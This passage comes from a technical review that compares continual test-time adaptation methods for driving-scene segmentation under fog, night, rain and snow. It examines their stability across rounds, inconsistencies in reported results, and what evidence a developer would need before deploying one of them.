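| EcoTTA | 3 | 56.0 | 55.8 | 35.3 |
| SVDP | 3 | 61.1 | 61.4 | 44.2 |
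| OBAO | 3 | 60.1 | 61.6 | 43.8 |
| Style bridging | 3 | 61.7 | 62.1 | 44.9 |

Three rounds are too few to establish long-term stability. Tent had lost 1.7 points by the third round, falling to 55.0, and 8.9 points by the tenth, so a three-round test would have shown less than a fifth of the decline. Three rounds contain 4,800 frames, which a camera running at 30 frames per second records in under three minutes.

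CoTTA has the best evidence of stability, with almost identical results across ten rounds. Its gain is a modest 1.9 points, and is smallest at night, where the source model is weakest. By the tenth round, it had gained only 0.7 points at night, compared with 3.1 in rain.

DAT started ahead of CoTTA, but its score fell from 61.1 to 61.0 to 60.2 over three rounds, although Ni and colleagues say it doesn't suffer the forgetting they see in Tent. Most of the loss came in rain, where the score fell from 65.4 to 63.0. DAT was still ahead of CoTTA after the third round, but two more drops as large as the last would remove that lead.

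DAT's lead over CoTTA was smaller on the simulated SHIFT drives, where the average mIoU was 64.0 for both the source model and Tent, 67.6 for CoTTA and 68.2 for DAT. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that these sequences are too short, and their frames too similar, to show much about forgetting.

EcoTTA was stable on both benchmarks, but it scored well above the source model on Cityscapes-C and below it in every round of the ACDC test by Zhu and colleagues. On ACDC it gained 2.4 points in the first rain segment and lost 4.5 in the first night segment. It may have done worse there partly because the small networks it attaches contain batch normalisation, which works poorly on single frames. Zhu and colleagues may also have used less suitable settings than EcoTTA's developers would have chosen.

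Freezing the main network didn't guarantee that prompt methods stayed stable. VDP's score barely changed over three rounds, while DePT's score in rain fell from 58.2 to 47.3.

Small differences in this table deserve little weight. Yi and colleagues and Wang, Fink and colleagues used the same network and dataset, but their source models scored 56.3 and 56.7, and CoTTA's gain was 1.3 points in one case and 1.9 in the other. Copying mistakes add to the uncertainty. The SAR row in the table by Zhu and colleagues is best ignored, because its scores in the first and third rounds are identical to Tent's in all four conditions, while its snow score jumps by more than ten points in between.

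### Scores gathered by a survey

Hybrid-TTA, which chooses between fine-tuning methods for each frame, has the highest score in the survey by Maharana and colleagues. They list it at 62.2 mIoU, with 45.5 at night, and describe it as about 20 times faster than comparable methods. The score of 62.2 would put it just ahead of style bridging, which averaged 61.9 over three rounds.

The comparison isn't safe, because several of the survey's other scores differ from those in the original papers:

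- Recomputed statistics: 55.3 in the survey, 52.0 in the original
- Tent: 54.2 and 52.3
- CoTTA: 59.3 and 58.6
- DAT: 61.6 and 60.8

The survey labels all of these results as ten-round, but Ni and colleagues tested DAT for three rounds. Discrepancies of 0.7 to 3.3 points are larger than the gap between Hybrid-TTA and style bridging, so we can't use these figures to rank the two methods.

Continual-MAE shows how much a score can depend on the source model. It estimates which image patches the model is least certain about and hides them. The model then learns to reconstruct edge directions in the hidden patches and to give the masked image the same label as the full one. Edge directions may survive a change of colour or brightness, so they provide a training signal that doesn't depend on pseudo-labels. As Maharana and colleagues point out, edge directions may carry little information about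 the right class when fog or darkness has removed the edges, and estimating the uncertainty takes several forward passes.

Zhu and colleagues ran Continual-MAE on ImageNet-C with two sets of starting weights for the same kind of vision transformer. Its average error was 42.5% with the first set and 51.6% with the second. On fog, the first set did worse, with an error of 64.3% compared with 34.2%. These are classification results, but they are a reason not to compare segmentation methods that start from different weights.

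### Style bridging with labelled synthetic scenes

Zhu and colleagues avoid the shortage of reliable labels by supplying the deployed model with a small set of labelled synthetic images, which the developer prepares in advance. For classification, an image generator can produce these images from class names. Segmentation needs a label for every pixel, so Zhu and colleagues use a few scenes from UrbanSyn, a synthetic driving dataset.

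For each incoming frame, the method does the following:

1. It uses a Fourier transform to separate the frame and a synthetic scene into amplitudes, which carry much of the style, and phases, which carry much of the layout. It then combines the frame's amplitudes with the scene's phases.
2. In an early layer of the network, it adjusts the features z of the restyled scene to the mean and standard deviation of the frame's features:

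   z̃ = σ_frame × (z − μ_scene) / σ_scene + μ_frame

3. It trains the model to predict the scene's known labels.
4. It pulls together features of the same class from the scene and the frame, using pseudo-labels for the frame.
5. It also trains the student and a moving-average teacher to agree on the frame.

In the example of the person at the kerb, the model would train on a synthetic pedestrian with the colours and contrast of the current fog. That pedestrian's label is correct even if the model has just classified the real one as "building". The restyling is approximate because it copies the overall look of the frame but has no information about distance, so it can't make the fog thicker around distant objects.

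In an ablation on ImageNet-C, the teacher and student alone had an error of 50.0%. Adding synthetic images with no change of style reduced it to 47.4%, restyling the images and their features reduced it to 44.6%, and pulling the classes together reduced it to 44.1%. Nearly half of the improvement therefore came from simply having correctly labelled images.

Zhu and colleagues did not repeat this ablation for segmentation, where the labelled scenes may matter even more. UrbanSyn supplies true labels for whole streets, and none of the other methods in the ACDC table trains on it. A developer could instead add the same scenes to the source model's training and then freeze the model. Without that baseline, we can't credit the five-point gain on ACDC to adaptation alone.

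The method copes well with small batches in classification. On ImageNet-C, its error rose from 36.1% with batches of 64 to 43.4% with single images, while DPCore's rose from 39.9% to 82.8%. The correct labels probably help, since they stay correct however few images arrive. The method also runs faster than CoTTA but uses more memory. On CIFAR-100-C, it took 9 times as long as the source model and used 19.9 GB, while CoTTA took 22 times as long and used 9.8 GB.

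### Medical images, detection and depth

Medical segmentation has a milder version of the same problems. The organ of interest may cover a small part of the image, and scans from different hospitals differ in brightness and texture. The 2025 medical benchmark that found entropy and consistency to be unstable signals for adaptation covers 20 methods and seven kinds of imaging. VPTTA's performance declined slightly with each repeat of the eye-image test, which is consistent with the street-scene results.

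An object detector can miss a person in fog entirely, whereas a segmentation model must label every pixel and so always makes some prediction there, even if it is wrong. If a detector trains only on its own confident boxes, the people it misses contribute nothing to the loss, and their absence can train it to classify such regions as background. Its confidence scores can still look stable because the remaining boxes are confident. The large performance drops that Michaelis and colleagues measured in frozen detectors suggest that many boxes may be missing.

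One way around this is to compare features with their source-domain values instead of relying on boxes. Zhu and colleagues include a method for detectors by Yoo and colleagues (2024) among those that do this. Feature matching still doesn't show whether a region has no pedestrians or the detector has missed them, so anyone checking for forgetting has to count missed objects separately for each class.

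Depth estimation cannot use prediction entropy as its loss, because a model that outputs one distance per pixel has no class probabilities. It can use a geometric error instead. If the estimated depths and the car's movement are right, they can be used to predict the next video frame from the current one, so the difference between the predicted and real frames gives an error without labels. Ni and colleagues describe a depth method that combines a branch trained this way with one trained on labelled depths, where the self-supervised branch provides pseudo-labels. Fog and rain weaken the signal because droplets, glare and moving reflections also change between frames, and a low geometric error then does not prove that the depths are correct.

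### Reading a result as an acceptance test

Style bridging has the highest three-round score in the ACDC table, so it is a good example for showing how to judge a published result before using a method in a car.

The average over three rounds is 61.9, against 56.7 for the source model, and this 5.2-point gain is far larger than the differences between laboratories. But the comparison lacks two baselines: the source model with averaged predictions and a frozen model trained on the same synthetic scenes.

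The average rose from 61.7 to 61.8 to 62.1, with no sign of collapse, but not every condition improved. Rain rose from 66.6 to 67.7 and night from 43.7 to 44.9, while snow fell from 64.7 to 64.4 and then 63.9. The 0.8-point loss on snow could be chance, or it could be the start of a decline hidden in the average by gains in other conditions. Zhu and colleagues measured the variation between runs only for classification, so the segmentation scores aren't enough to tell which, though running more rounds could settle it.

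The method scores lowest at night, with 44.9 in the last round. That is 4.6 points above the source model's score but 27 points below the method's score in fog, and it may still be too low for safe driving.

Zhu and colleagues report IoU averaged over 19 classes, so a serious loss on a rare class is possible even if the average rises by 5.2 points. "Rider" could lose 30 points and the average would still rise by that much if the other 18 classes gained about 7 each. A developer needs the IoU of "person", "rider" and "bicycle" in each condition and round before accepting the result.

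**Source performance.** Zhu and colleagues test on a stream of fog, night, rain and snow, and give no segmentation score for clear Cityscapes images after adaptation. Their results therefore don't show whether the synthetic scenes protect or damage clear-weather performance. The scenes might protect it because their labels are correct, or damage it because the model sees them only in the style of bad weather.

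This evidence supports testing style bridging further, but not releasing it. The same is true of CoTTA, for different reasons. Its score stayed flat over ten rounds, which is better evidence of stability, but its gain is much smaller, and its score on clear streets after the tenth round is also unknown.
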